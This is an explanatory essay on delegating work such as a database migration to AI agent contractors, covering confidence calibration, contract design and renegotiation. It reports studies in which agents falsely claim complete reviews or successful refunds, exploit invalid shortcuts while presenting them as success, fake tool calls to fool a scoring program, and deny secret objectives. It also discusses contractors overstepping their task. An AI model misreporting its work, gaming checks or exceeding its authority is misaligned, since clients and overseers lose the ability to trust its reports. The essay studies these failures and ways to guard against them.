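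In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked the agent doing the work to state its confidence after every tool call. They tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 programming tasks. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked, whereas confidence in Claude Opus fell in the other study. The difference may come from who was asked, or from the models and tasks. A client can't interpret a rise or fall in confidence without knowing how that contractor's estimates usually change.

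Some models learned from their failures. In another of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. The researchers chose jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was declining roughly half the time by the fifth job and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and roughly broke even. The models' choices were reasonable given their estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came mainly from errors in those estimates.

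Newer models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its rate by 38 and 41 points. Qwen3.5-9B also hardly ever asked for help in Zhang's smartphone tests. Those tests used different tasks, but its overconfidence here suggests that it rarely asked partly because it didn't recognise when it was likely to fail.

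A client can correct for a contractor's overconfidence by recording its estimates and results. If jobs that the contractor rates as 75 percent likely to succeed do so 35 percent of the time, the client should treat a 75 percent estimate as 35 percent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before being treated as a probability.

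Recalibration can't add information that the estimates lack, though. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a successful task received a higher estimate than a failed one. For the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex made after the work, this happened 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A statistical correction made these estimates match the success rate almost exactly, but most of the corrected estimates would have to be close to 35 percent. The client would know how often this contractor fails, but not much about which jobs to check.

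### Claims to have finished

An agent that predicts success may misjudge a hard problem, but one that reports what it has already done can consult the record of its actions. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues compared agents' reports with those records in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They gave 12 recent models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

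In 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The table shows what the agent reported in those runs, for six of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Runs | Left files unopened | Admitted it | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
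| Grok 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All 12 models | 1,140 | 774 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

In these runs, an agent's claim to have opened every file was more likely to be false than true. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if they had made the claim in all 366, only 47 percent of their claims would have been true.

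The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32 percent. Agents that admitted leaving files out missed 77 percent, but their clients at least knew the review was incomplete.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers used only five scenarios and designed them to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

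*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) checked agents' claims against the state of a database instead of a record of actions. In simulated customer service, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database showed none. Agents falsely reported success in 45 percent of failed airline runs and 47 percent of failed retail runs. Most runs succeeded, so false reports occurred in about 6 percent of all 9,876 runs, which also included telecoms tasks.

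Advani also tested whether other language models could detect the false reports by reading the conversation. Given one real and one false success, the best model would have picked out the false one only about 65 percent of the time, because the models treated confident closing sentences as evidence that the agent had finished. A simple program based on word frequencies reached 83 percent on tasks it hadn't seen, but it had learned from thousands of runs with known outcomes, which a client with one migration doesn't have.

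None of this shows whether the agents noticed the gaps they failed to report. *BAITBENCH* (2026) offers some evidence by planting invalid shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examining what agents wrote in 681 runs where they exploited one. In 43 percent of these runs, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a successful strategy. These agents knew they had used a shortcut, though they may not have considered it a fault. The figure is approximate because another language model classified the texts.

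### Training models to admit failures

Developers can train models to disclose more. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The model answered a factual question correctly in half of them and wrongly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

The researchers tested the model on longer tasks in which it had secret instructions as well as the user's request. In one, it had to book flights for a group of visitors using only American Airlines, even when other flights were much cheaper, and keep this aim secret. When the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained version nearly always admitted it. In runs without a secret aim, the trained version falsely confessed to having one at most 1 percent of the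 time. Its F1 score of 0.98 implies that it still denied a real secret aim about 4 percent of the time.

The confessions were often incomplete. Follow-up questions drew out between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task. Questions about whether the model had done anything harmful worked less well than direct questions about hidden objectives. After the training, the model was as likely as before to pursue its secret aim and avoid detection.

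A secret instruction is easier to disclose than most failures in a migration, because the model can read it in its own prompt. The trained model reported its secret aim whether or not it had achieved it. An agent that has lost track of which tables it checked can't look that up in its prompt, so these results don't show that the same training would make it report the gap.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI used training of this kind to reduce false claims by its o3 model, giving it impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. Nobody ran the same test with and without the training, so it may have helped, but it evidently didn't solve the problem.

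A model can also learn to predict its failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents according to how well their stated confidence matched the outcome. This produced a usable early warning without making the agents less successful. The agents got better at recognising which tasks they were likely to fail, but they did not reliably learn to tell which attempts at the same task would fail. A client could use such a warning to decide which jobs to give a stronger contractor, but it would still have to check the finished work. The main results come from small models in two text-based simulations.

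### A contractor that wants something slightly different

A contractor may know the facts and still have a reason to misreport them. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed how much a client can learn from such a contractor when the client cannot check the report. They showed that, under standard assumptions, the contractor in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reports only which range contains the truth.

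For example, the contractor finds damaged addresses that will cost between 0 and 100 dollars to clean, with every amount equally likely. Only the contractor knows the actual amount. The client wants to approve exactly what the work costs, but the contractor wants 10 dollars more as a margin. If θ is the true cost and a is the approved amount, both in units of 100 dollars, the client's loss is (a − θ)² and the contractor's is (a − θ − 0.1)². MIT OpenCourseWare presents this version, with squared losses and a fixed bias, as a special case of the general model.

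An exact report wouldn't be credible. If the client always approved what the contractor reported, a contractor with a true cost of 50 dollars would report 60. If the client deducted 10 dollars to compensate, the contractor would report 70. A vaguer report can be credible, and these steps find one.

1. Suppose the contractor says only "low" or "high", depending on whether θ is below or above some boundary x.
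2. The client's best response is to approve the average cost in the range. That is x/2 after "low" and (1 + x)/2 after "high".
3. At the boundary, the contractor must be indifferent between the two words, or it would use one of them in cases that belong to the other. The amount it wants there, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two approvals:

   x + 0.1 = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = (1 + 2x)/4.

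4. Multiplying by 4 gives 4x + 0.4 = 1 + 2x, so x = 0.3. The client approves 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".
5. Within a range of length L, the client's average squared error is L²/12. The true cost falls in that range with probability L, so the range contributes L³/12 to the expected loss. The total is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.37/12, or about 0.031.

The contractor has no reason to lie about the range. If the cleaning costs 20 dollars, the contractor wants 30, which is closer to the 15 it gets for reporting "low" than to the 65 it gets for reporting "high". If the cleaning costs 35, the contractor wants 45, which is closer to 65 than to 15.

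A report with three ranges can't work here because the condition in step 3 makes each range 0.4 longer than the one before it. Three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. Without any report, the client would approve 50 dollars and expect a loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-word report removes nearly two-thirds of that loss.

The same calculation gives the most informative report for other differences between what the two sides want.

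| Extra amount the contractor wants | Ranges in the most informative report | Client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 7 | 0.003 |
| 5 dollars | 3 | 0.016 |
| 10 dollars | 2 | 0.031 |
| 20 dollars | 2 | 0.061 |
| 25 dollars or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

These figures are the best case for the client. Lecture notes from Columbia University state that whenever a report with several ranges is possible, so are reports with fewer, down to a single range that gives the client no information. If the client ignores every report, the contractor has no reason to make its reports informative.

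The contractor also loses when the client can't believe it. Its expected loss with the two-word report is about 0.041. If the client knew the exact cost and approved that amount, the contractor would lose only 0.01, because it would always be 10 dollars short of what it wanted. A contractor in this position should be willing to pay something for a way to prove the cost.

The model assumes that the client and contractor deal with each other only once, and that the client knows how far the contractor's aims differ from its own. In practice the client rarely knows this, so it may discount an honest report or accept a slanted one.

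### What makes a report more credible

The contractor can attach checks that the client can rerun. If the report includes the program that compared the two databases, the client can run it again and see whether it gets the same result. Rerunning the program guards against an invented result, but a program that compares postcodes as numbers will pass the damaged postcodes again.

The contractor may also have chosen evidence that makes its work look good. If 2 percent of the copied records are damaged, a random sample of fifty will contain no damaged records about 36 percent of the time. A contractor that draws three samples and attaches the best one can show a clean sample 74 percent of the time, and the client will get the same clean result when it repeats the comparison on those records. This is another reason for the client to choose the sample itself after delivery.

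Logs can show what the contractor did if it can't edit them. Smyth and colleagues could identify false claims only because their software had recorded every file the agents read. They also cite METR, which evaluates AI models, on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. These agents expected a scoring program to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. This is another reason to rely on the database server's log rather than the contractor's.

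Even an accurate log doesn't show that the contractor understood what it read. In the file reviews, agents failed to report a planted defect about 17 percent of the time even when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it. An agent may also open a file without reading much of it. Among the runs that opened every file, 18 percent covered less than half of the lines.

If the client has a log to compare against, it can spot-check the report instead of verifying every claim. Suppose the contractor lists 40 tables as checked but skipped four of them. If the client looks up ten at random in the log, it has a 70 percent chance of finding at least one false entry, which would be a reason to check the rest. If all ten are correct, the client has good evidence that most of the list is true, but a sample of ten would miss a single skipped table three times out of four.

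Expecting a check can deter a contractor from cutting corners, so it may also make the contractor's reports more honest. In Advani's telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could verify whether a repair had worked, contractors falsely reported success in only 3 percent of failures. The tasks also differed in other ways from those in airlines and retail, so the check may not explain the whole difference in false reporting.

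Finally, the client can avoid punishing the contractor for reporting bad news. Suppose a contractor gets 20 dollars for a finished job and nothing if the client discovers a false claim. If the chance of discovery is 25 percent, a false claim is worth 15 dollars on average, so a contractor that cares only about money will admit failure only if an admission pays at least that much. But paying 15 dollars for an admission weakens the incentive to do the work, because a contractor that would have to spend more than 5 dollars to finish the job would do better to give up and say so.

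Better checking eases this conflict. If the client catches three out of four false claims, a false claim is worth 5 dollars to the contractor. The client then needs to pay no more than that for an admission, and the contractor still gains by finishing any job that costs it less than 15 dollars.

For a language model, the rewards that matter may be those it received in training. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may score an honest report of partial work lower than a false claim of completion, which would teach the model to claim more than it did. They didn't test this, but OpenAI has blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. A grader could instead reward accuracy by comparing the report with the full record of the work. That would remove a reason to hide failures, but a model that doesn't know the zeros are missing would still write "none"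 under deviations.

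## How can the two sides change the task once work has begun?

An accurate report can show that the agreement no longer fits the job. Suppose that on Tuesday the contractor finds an archive table with 12,000 customers nobody had counted, which brings the total to 52,000. Copying 52,000 records at 0.4 cents each would cost 208 dollars, which is over budget. The contractor has done nothing that the client needs to correct. The client can tell the contractor to leave the archive out, but if the retailer wants those customers moved, the two sides must agree on new terms.

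### Why agreements leave things open

Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, argue that a contract listing every event that might affect the job, and what each side must do if it happens, is often impractical for software agents that serve different owners. First, the owners don't know everything that might happen, and programming even the events they do know about into an agent is laborious and prone to error. Second, events combine, so ten events that may or may not occur produce 1,024 possible situations. Third, only one side can see some events, and it may lie about them, as a contractor might lie about the cost of cleaning up addresses.

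Most agreements leave some events for the two sides to deal with as they arise. Any of the main terms may need to change.

| Term | What might happen | Change the two sides could agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The retailer sells its furniture business. | Move only the remaining customers. |
| Method | The old system's export program keeps crashing. | Copy from a backup file instead. |
| Budget | The archive holds 12,000 uncounted customers. | Add 48 dollars. |
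| Deadline | The old database closes for two days of maintenance. | Finish on Sunday. |
| Data access | Some customer numbers make sense only alongside the orders table. | Let the contractor read that table. |
| Contractor's powers | Test records in the new database block the copying. | Let the contractor delete the test records. |

A change to one term often affects another. For example, finishing a day earlier may require a faster and more expensive machine, so the two sides should settle the date and the budget together. Tomašev and colleagues expect that contractors will fairly often need more resources than they were given, because it is hard to make precise estimates in complex environments.

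### The right to reopen negotiation

The terms of the delegation include whether the contractor may ask for such changes. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the freedom to start or restart negotiation as a separate kind of autonomy, called meta-autonomy. A contractor can have it without any choice of method. For example, it might have to run the client's script line by line but be free to reply that line 40 will fail and suggest a replacement. Another contractor might be free to copy the records however it likes but have no right to renegotiate the deadline or budget. If it found the archive, it would have to absorb the extra cost or break the agreement.

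In Falcone and Castelfranchi's account, the client adjusts the contractor's freedom when its trust in the contractor changes. The contractor adjusts its own freedom when it has more or less confidence than the client in its ability or in the circumstances. For example, a contractor that doubts it can tell whether two customers are the same person could ask the client to take back that part of the job.

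Each request to reopen negotiation takes the client's time, and a contractor that can reopen any term at any time may bid low and ask for more later. The client can limit renegotiation to named events, such as a record count more than 5 percent above the estimate, but such a list can't cover surprises. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a clause that allows renegotiation after unforeseen external events, along with compensation for the contractor if the client cancels, so that the contract protects both sides.

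A contractor may also fail to use the right to propose changes. Tomašev and colleagues point to aviation and medicine, where large differences in rank can keep junior staff from voicing concerns. They suggest that AI agents may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request, because language models tend to agree with users and follow instructions. They don't test this on contractors. A simple precaution would be to add a line to the report template where the contractor can list any terms it would change.

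### More help than the client asked for

A contractor sometimes changes the task without asking. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify what a willing contractor does by comparing it with what the client delegated. For example, the client might ask the contractor to copy all 40,000 records with the old system's export program.

| Level of help | Relation to the request | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
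| Literal help | The contractor does exactly what the client delegated. | It copies the records with the export program. |
| Overhelp | It does more, without changing the client's plan. | It copies them with the export program, then lists customers whose addresses look incomplete. |
| Critical help | It achieves the results that matter but changes the plan. | It loads the records from a backup file, which is faster. |
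| Critical overhelp | It does more and also changes the plan. | It loads them from the backup file and lists the incomplete addresses. |
| Hyper-critical help | It serves an interest that the client had overlooked, and neither carries out the request nor fully achieves its result. | It finds that anyone on the internet can read the new database, so it copies nothing and closes off access. |

Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2024), in *Redefining User Expectations*, give a longer list that includes sub help, in which the contractor achieves only part of the task. Moving 30,000 of the 40,000 customers would be an example.

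A contractor can have good reasons to depart from a request. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that clients have limited and sometimes incorrect knowledge of the work, so what they ask for may be impossible, useless or harmful to their other goals. There may also be a better way to do the work. Falcone and Castelfranchi think most of the resulting conflicts end quickly, because the contractor means to help and the client usually expects some initiative. In their terms, the contractor is entitled to do something when both sides know the client has committed not to oppose it or be astonished by it.

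Falcone and Castelfranchi call the remaining disputes "collaborative conflicts". One cause is poor coordination. If the contractor renumbers customers to remove gaps, the program that will write to them on Saturday may still use the old numbers. Even when nothing breaks, the contractor may waste money on work that another agent is already doing. A conflict can also arise because the client knows that the contractor's idea won't work. For instance, the contractor may want to use a backup file from last Wednesday, which lacks every customer who has joined since then.

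Other conflicts are about what the contractor is allowed to decide. A contractor that merges two records may be right that they belong to the same person, but the retailer may allow only its data manager to make that decision. The retailer can then object even though the merge did no harm.

*Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone, 2000) leaves out misunderstandings and conflicts that arise from the contractor's own interests. In practice, a client may be unable to tell these from sincere help.

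### Proposing a change or making it

These conflicts suggest that a contractor should propose a change before acting if other agents rely on the part of the plan that would change, because the contractor may not know the rest of the plan. It should also do so when the client might know of an objection, as with the old backup file, unless asking would cause more trouble than it could prevent. A contractor should never make a change that requires more money, a later date or wider powers without agreement, because it has no authority to grant these.

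The contractor could make a change itself and report it afterwards if it can undo the change, already has the power to make it, and affects only its own part of the work. For example, it could reduce its batches from 1,000 records to 500 and mention this under deviations in its next report. Overhelp, in which the contractor does more than it was asked to do, can seem harmless because it leaves the client's plan unchanged, but it may use money and data in ways the client never approved. For instance, checking addresses by sending them to an outside service would disclose customers' details.

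The exposed database is a harder case. The contractor should stop copying and tell the client at once, because continuing would expose more customers. Closing off access would go beyond its task, which was only to fill the database. But if the database already holds 10,000 customers' details, waiting for an answer could do real damage. The client can prepare for this by authorizing a narrow emergency step in advance, such as taking the new database offline, which is easy to reverse.

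Like the question in Monday's report, a proposal should state what will happen if the client doesn't answer. The contractor could write: "The archive holds 12,000 more customers. Moving them would take another 12 hours and cost another 48 dollars. Unless you agree, I'll move the original 40,000 and leave the archive alone." The old terms stay in force until the client agrees, so the contractor gains nothing if the client doesn't reply.

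### The museum-robot experiment

Cantucci, Marini and Falcone studied how people react when a contractor departs from their request. In *Effects of Robot's Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, they compared literal with critical help at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, an exhibition hall in Rome. The 84 participants were visitors who had finished looking at the real exhibitions. *Redefining User Expectations* reports the same experiment.

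A small humanoid robot called Nao asked each visitor about their favourite and least favourite artistic periods, how much detail they wanted, and how many other people they would tolerate in a room. It then guided them through two virtual tours on a screen, drawn from 344 artworks. In the literal tour, it chose the most relevant works from the visitor's preferred period. In the critical tour, it could include important works from other periods and considered how crowded each virtual room was. Background noise and visual interference over the pictures simulated the crowds. Visitors took the tours in random order and answered three questions after each.

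| Question | Scale | Average after literal help | Average after critical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| How satisfied are you with the quality of the visit? | 1 to 5 | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| How satisfied are you with the robot's choice, compared with the preferences you stated? | 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| How surprised are you by the robot's choices? | −5 (negative) to 5 (positive) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

On average, visitors preferred the critical tour but were more satisfied with the robot's choices when it followed their request. Critical help also pleasantly surprised them slightly more. All three differences were statistically significant.

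The evidence that visitors preferred the critical tour is weaker than the average suggests. The preference was significant only among visitors who took that tour first. Those who began with the literal tour rated the two about equally, although the paper's discussion describes the effect as independent of order. Visitors who took the critical tour first may have found the literal tour disappointing because they had already seen a wider selection. The critical tour may also have scored better because the robot took crowding into account, which presumably spared visitors some of the noise.

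Visitors rated the robot's choices lower in both orders, but the wording of the question may explain part of the difference. It asked visitors to compare the robot's choices with their stated preferences, so a tour built only from those preferences was likely to score well.

The stakes were also low, because a visitor who disliked a tour lost only a few minutes. A retailer whose contractor used the wrong backup file would presumably be less forgiving. Still, the results fit Falcone and Castelfranchi's view that a client can object to a contractor's initiative even when it likes the outcome. The experiment didn't include a version in which the robot proposed its changes before making them.

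### Leaving for a set penalty

If the two sides can't agree on a change, one of them may want to leave. Sandholm and Lesser point out that Contract Net's termination message works because the contractors there cooperate and don't mind losing effort without compensation, whereas a contractor working for its own profit would mind. They propose leveled commitment contracts, in which either side may leave at any time for any reason by paying the other a penalty fixed at the start. The size of the penalty sets the level of commitment, which ranges from none, when there is no penalty, to total, when the penalty is so high that neither side will ever leave.

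In a smaller job, for example, the contractor might agree to move the retailer's supplier records for 100 dollars, with a 20-dollar penalty for leaving, and then find after signing that the work will cost it 130 dollars.

| What happens | Contractor's loss | Client's net payment |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor finishes the job | 30 | 100 |
| It leaves, and a replacement charges 120 | 20 | 100 |
| It leaves, and a replacement charges 140 | 20 | 120 |

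If a replacement charges 120 dollars, the contractor saves 10 dollars by leaving, and the penalty covers the client's extra cost. Nobody has to prove that the contractor's costs have risen, because the reason for leaving doesn't matter.

If a replacement charges 140 dollars, the contractor still saves 10 by leaving, but the client pays 20 more. Sandholm and Lesser acknowledge that leaving can harm one side more than it helps the other. Here the two can avoid that loss by renegotiating the price to 115 dollars. Both then do better than if the contractor leaves, because the contractor loses 15 instead of 20 and the client pays 115 instead of 120.

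Alternatively, the penalty could equal the difference between the old price and the replacement's. Tomašev and colleagues suggest this for a contractor that defaults on a task that the client then auctions again. If the replacement charged 140 dollars, the penalty would be 40, so the contractor would do better to finish and lose 30. If the replacement charged 120, the penalty would be only 20, and the contractor would still leave. But the contractor doesn't know the penalty when it decides. Sandholm and Lesser make this objection to a similar rule in the US Federal Communications Commission's auction of radio bandwidth. A bidder that withdrew had to cover the difference if the next sale brought less, which protected the seller but exposed the bidder to considerable risk.

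Leveled commitment can also make a deal possible when no binding contract would suit both sides. In one of Sandholm and Lesser's examples, the client's best offer from another contractor is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars, and the contractor's best offer from another client is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 110. Neither side has seen its other offer yet. The client expects to pay 50 dollars elsewhere, so it won't commit to paying more. The contractor expects to earn 55 elsewhere and won't commit to working for less, so no fixed price suits both.

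They can still agree on a price of 52.50 dollars, with a penalty of 30 for the client and 20 for the contractor. The client then expects to pay about 45.80 after penalties, and the contractor expects to receive about 61.70. Each can take an unusually good outside offer if one arrives, and otherwise keeps the contract.

These mathematical results assume that both parties care only about average profit and know how likely each outside offer is. The model also leaves out half-finished work, so the migration contract should require a contractor that leaves early to hand over its conversion rules and a list of what it has copied. Sandholm and Lesser suggest penalties that rise over time, partly to stop agents from endlessly signing and leaving contracts. Rising penalties would also suit the migration, because a client has less time to find a replacement on Thursday than on Monday. According to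 Sandholm and Lesser, Mitsubishi has used leveled commitment in an electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

### Waiting for the other side to leave

The side that leaves pays the penalty to the other, so each may stay in a bad contract, hoping the other will leave first.

In the 100-dollar job, suppose the contractor has to decide first and thinks there is a probability p that the client is about to cancel. If the contractor leaves, it loses 20 dollars. If it stays, it gains 20 when the client cancels and loses 30 when it doesn't, so on average it gains

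20p − 30(1 − p).

If p is above one in five, this is better than losing 20, so the contractor would stay and hope, although a replacement could do the work for 10 dollars less. If the client is hoping for the same thing, the two may complete a job that neither wants.

The example with the two outside offers shows the same effect. A contractor that ignored the client's likely decision would leave for any job that paid more than 72.50 dollars, the contract price plus the penalty. But there is a 22.5 percent chance that the client will leave and pay the contractor 30 dollars. Once the contractor takes this into account, it leaves only for a job that pays more than about 87 dollars. Sandholm and Lesser show that leveled commitment can benefit both sides despite this reluctance to leave.

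The order of decisions also matters, because the side that decides last knows whether the other has left and has no reason to stay in the hope of collecting a penalty. Each side would therefore prefer to decide last. Sandholm and Lesser suggest that both sides send their decisions encrypted and release the keys only after each has received the other's message, so neither can see the other's decision before making its own. Under this arrangement, if the penalties cancel out when both leave, the contractor in the 100-dollar job leaves unless it thinks the chance of the client leaving is above one in three. This makes it less reluctant to leave than when it had to decide first.

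The problem disappears when only one side's circumstances can change. If the contract suited the client at the start and its circumstances haven't changed, the client won't leave, and the contractor gains nothing by waiting. In many small jobs, the client's plans are probably fixed and only the contractor's costs are uncertain.

### Hold-up

Renegotiation can also let one side exploit the other. Once work has begun, one or both sides may have spent money they can't recover or may find it expensive to change partners. Economists call it hold-up when one side uses this to extract better terms.

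Suppose the contractor is moving the 40,000 records for a fixed price of 200 dollars. It has spent 120 dollars copying the first 30,000 and needs another 40 to finish. If the client pays only on completion, it can announce that it will pay just 60. The contractor gains 20 dollars by finishing and nothing by quitting, so it may accept, even though it will lose 100 dollars on the whole job. Taking the client to court over a job of this size would probably cost the contractor more than it would recover.

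Paying as the work proceeds protects the contractor but exposes the client to demands for more money. Suppose the client has paid 150 dollars for the first 30,000 records and owes 50 for the rest. A replacement would charge 110, because it would first have to learn how the two databases are organised. The contractor can therefore demand almost 110 dollars for work it had agreed to do for 50.

The possibility of hold-up does harm even if nobody attempts it. A contractor that fears hold-up may refuse to build a conversion program that only this retailer could use, even though the program would make the job cheaper. Honest requests for more money also become harder to believe, because a contractor whose costs have risen sends the same message as one that asks only because it knows a replacement would charge a lot.

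Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, discusses two kinds of contract as remedies. An option contract gives the buyer the right, but not the duty, to buy at a set price. A requirements contract obliges the buyer to get whatever it turns out to need from one seller. Rasmusen argues that neither commits the parties to work that is no longer worth doing, which helps when breaking an ordinary contract would be too costly. He adds that a requirements contract evens out the seller's profits, which allows a lower price. For example, a retailer that expected more migrations could promise them all to one contractor at a set price per record, and the contractor could then afford to build the conversion program.

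The freedom to renegotiate can also weaken terms that are meant to motivate the contractor. Suppose the contract lets the client cancel without paying if the job isn't finished by midnight on Friday. At midnight, 39,000 records are in place and the rest would take another hour. Both sides would gain from an extension, so a contractor that foresees this on Monday has less reason to hurry.

*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) studies a similar problem in firms that use debt to commit themselves to aggressive production. Renegotiation may undermine the commitment when both parties have the same information, but generally doesn't when one party knows more. The paper also shows that some debt contracts can survive renegotiation. In the migration, a late fee of 5 dollars an hour would be harder to renegotiate away than the threat of cancellation. Waiving the fee would only move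 money from the client to the contractor, so the client would have little reason to agree.

### Safeguards

A price formula sets in advance how some changes will affect the budget. The contract could raise the budget by 0.4 cents for every record above 40,000, using the client's count. With 52,000 records, the budget would rise to 248 dollars, which covers the copying and keeps the 40-dollar margin for repairs. The contractor couldn't use the archive as leverage, because the two sides would already have agreed on its price. A formula works only when both sides can check the quantity and expected that it might change.

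A backup contractor limits how much the first one can demand. If the retailer shares the database layouts with a second contractor at the start, the cost of a replacement for the last 10,000 records might fall from 110 dollars to 70. The most the first contractor could demand above the agreed 50 dollars would then fall from 60 dollars to 20. Keeping a backup ready costs money, so it makes most sense for long jobs in which the contractor learns a lot that a replacement would also have to learn. Requiring the contractor to document its conversion rules as it works has a similar effect and is usually cheaper.

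The two sides also need to know which terms are in force. If the client agrees to include the archive and then changes the postcode format while the contractor is still applying the first change, the two may be working from different terms. They can avoid this by numbering each version of the terms and recording who accepted it and the first record it applies to. The old version stays in force until both sides accept the new one, and each report names the version the contractor is following. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend writing permissions as code, so that an organisation can track versions of the rules and check them before using them.

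Changing the contractor's powers requires a further rule, because the agent that negotiates the price may not have the authority to grant those powers. For example, the client agent may be able to read the payments table but not be allowed to give anyone else access. Tomašev and colleagues propose meta-permissions, which govern the permissions that an agent may grant to others. An agent that can't judge whether a contractor is trustworthy enough would need an outside verifier to approve the transfer of permissions. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend limiting which operations a contractor can perform as well as which data it can access, so that it could read certain rows but not change them.

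Requests for wider powers are safest kept separate from talks about money and dates. On Thursday night, a contractor might offer to finish by Friday if the client gives it full control of the new database. A client agent with a deadline has a strong reason to say yes. If only the retailer's security manager can approve the request, the deadline puts less pressure on the decision, and the manager can offer something narrower, such as permission to add records until Friday at midnight.

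## How much discretion should the contractor keep?

The contractor has permission to add records until Friday at midnight, but that doesn't settle which decisions the contractor should make alone. The contractor knows more about the two databases than the client does and can act at once, which is a reason to leave decisions to it. But the goals are the client's, and the client bears the loss if customers' details are wrong.

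### Discretion, reports and inspection

The example of the damaged addresses illustrates this trade-off with numbers. Only the contractor knows what the cleaning will cost, from 0 to 100 dollars, and it wants to spend 10 dollars more than the cost. The table compares four ways of deciding how much to spend. As before, the loss is the squared error, with the error measured in units of 100 dollars.

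| Who settles the amount | Result | Client's expected loss | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client, with no information | It approves 50 dollars. | 0.083 | $25.00 |
| The client, after the contractor's report | It approves 15 or 65 dollars. | 0.031 | $14.50 |
| The contractor | It spends the true cost plus 10 dollars. | 0.010 | $10.00 |
| The client, after a perfect inspection | It approves the true cost. | The cost of inspecting | None |

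Giving the contractor discretion works better than having it report to the client, because the contractor then uses everything it knows. With discretion, it always overspends by exactly 10 dollars. A client that hears only "high" approves 65 dollars for a job that may cost anywhere from 30 to 100, so it can be wrong by as much as 35 dollars.

A perfect inspection is worth buying only if it costs less than 0.01, the loss from giving the contractor full discretion. A client that overlooks that option and compares inspection only with the contractor's report would pay up to 0.031, about three times what it should.

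Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, generalizes this result. A client does better handing over the decision than relying on a better-informed contractor's report, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the client's uncertainty. In the example, discretion is better than deciding without information until the contractor wants about 29 dollars extra. Reports stop carrying any information once the contractor wants 25 dollars extra, so discretion is better whenever a report would be useful.

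The client's uncertainty matters as much as its conflict with the contractor. If the client already knew that the cleaning would cost between 40 and 60 dollars, it could approve 50 and be wrong by 5 dollars on average. The contractor would still overspend by 10 dollars, so the client should decide.

A spending cap can improve on full discretion. A cap of 90 dollars changes nothing for jobs that cost up to 80 dollars. For jobs that cost more, the contractor spends 90 dollars, which is off by 5 dollars on average instead of 10. The expected loss falls from 0.010 to 0.009. For a contractor that wants 20 dollars extra, a cap of 80 dollars reduces the loss from 0.040 to 0.029.

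Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the client worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The power to refuse helped the client in the off-switch game, but that client knew whether the action was good, and the contractor had no interests of its own. A client that knows less than the contractor may refuse sound proposals, and a contractor that expects this has a reason to propose whatever will pass.

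Some kinds of report can work better than giving the contractor discretion. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who receives a junior official's reports through a senior official with the opposite bias. For some degrees of disagreement, the minister does better with these filtered reports than by handing over the decision.

### Disasters, unknown aims and bad estimates

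In this model, the worst a contractor can do is overspend by 10 dollars, but a contractor with full discretion over the migration could also delete the customer table, which would cost 10,000 dollars. Judged by average error alone, discretion saves the client 4.50 dollars compared with a report. If discretion brings even a 1 in 2,200 chance of the deletion, the expected damage cancels that saving.

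The client in the model also knows what the contractor wants. Suppose instead that the contractor is equally likely to want nothing extra or 40 dollars extra, which averages 20 dollars. The client's average loss would be 0.04 if the contractor always wanted 20 dollars extra, but it is 0.08 with this unpredictable contractor, almost as much as deciding with no information. The loss is squared, so the large overspend counts heavily.

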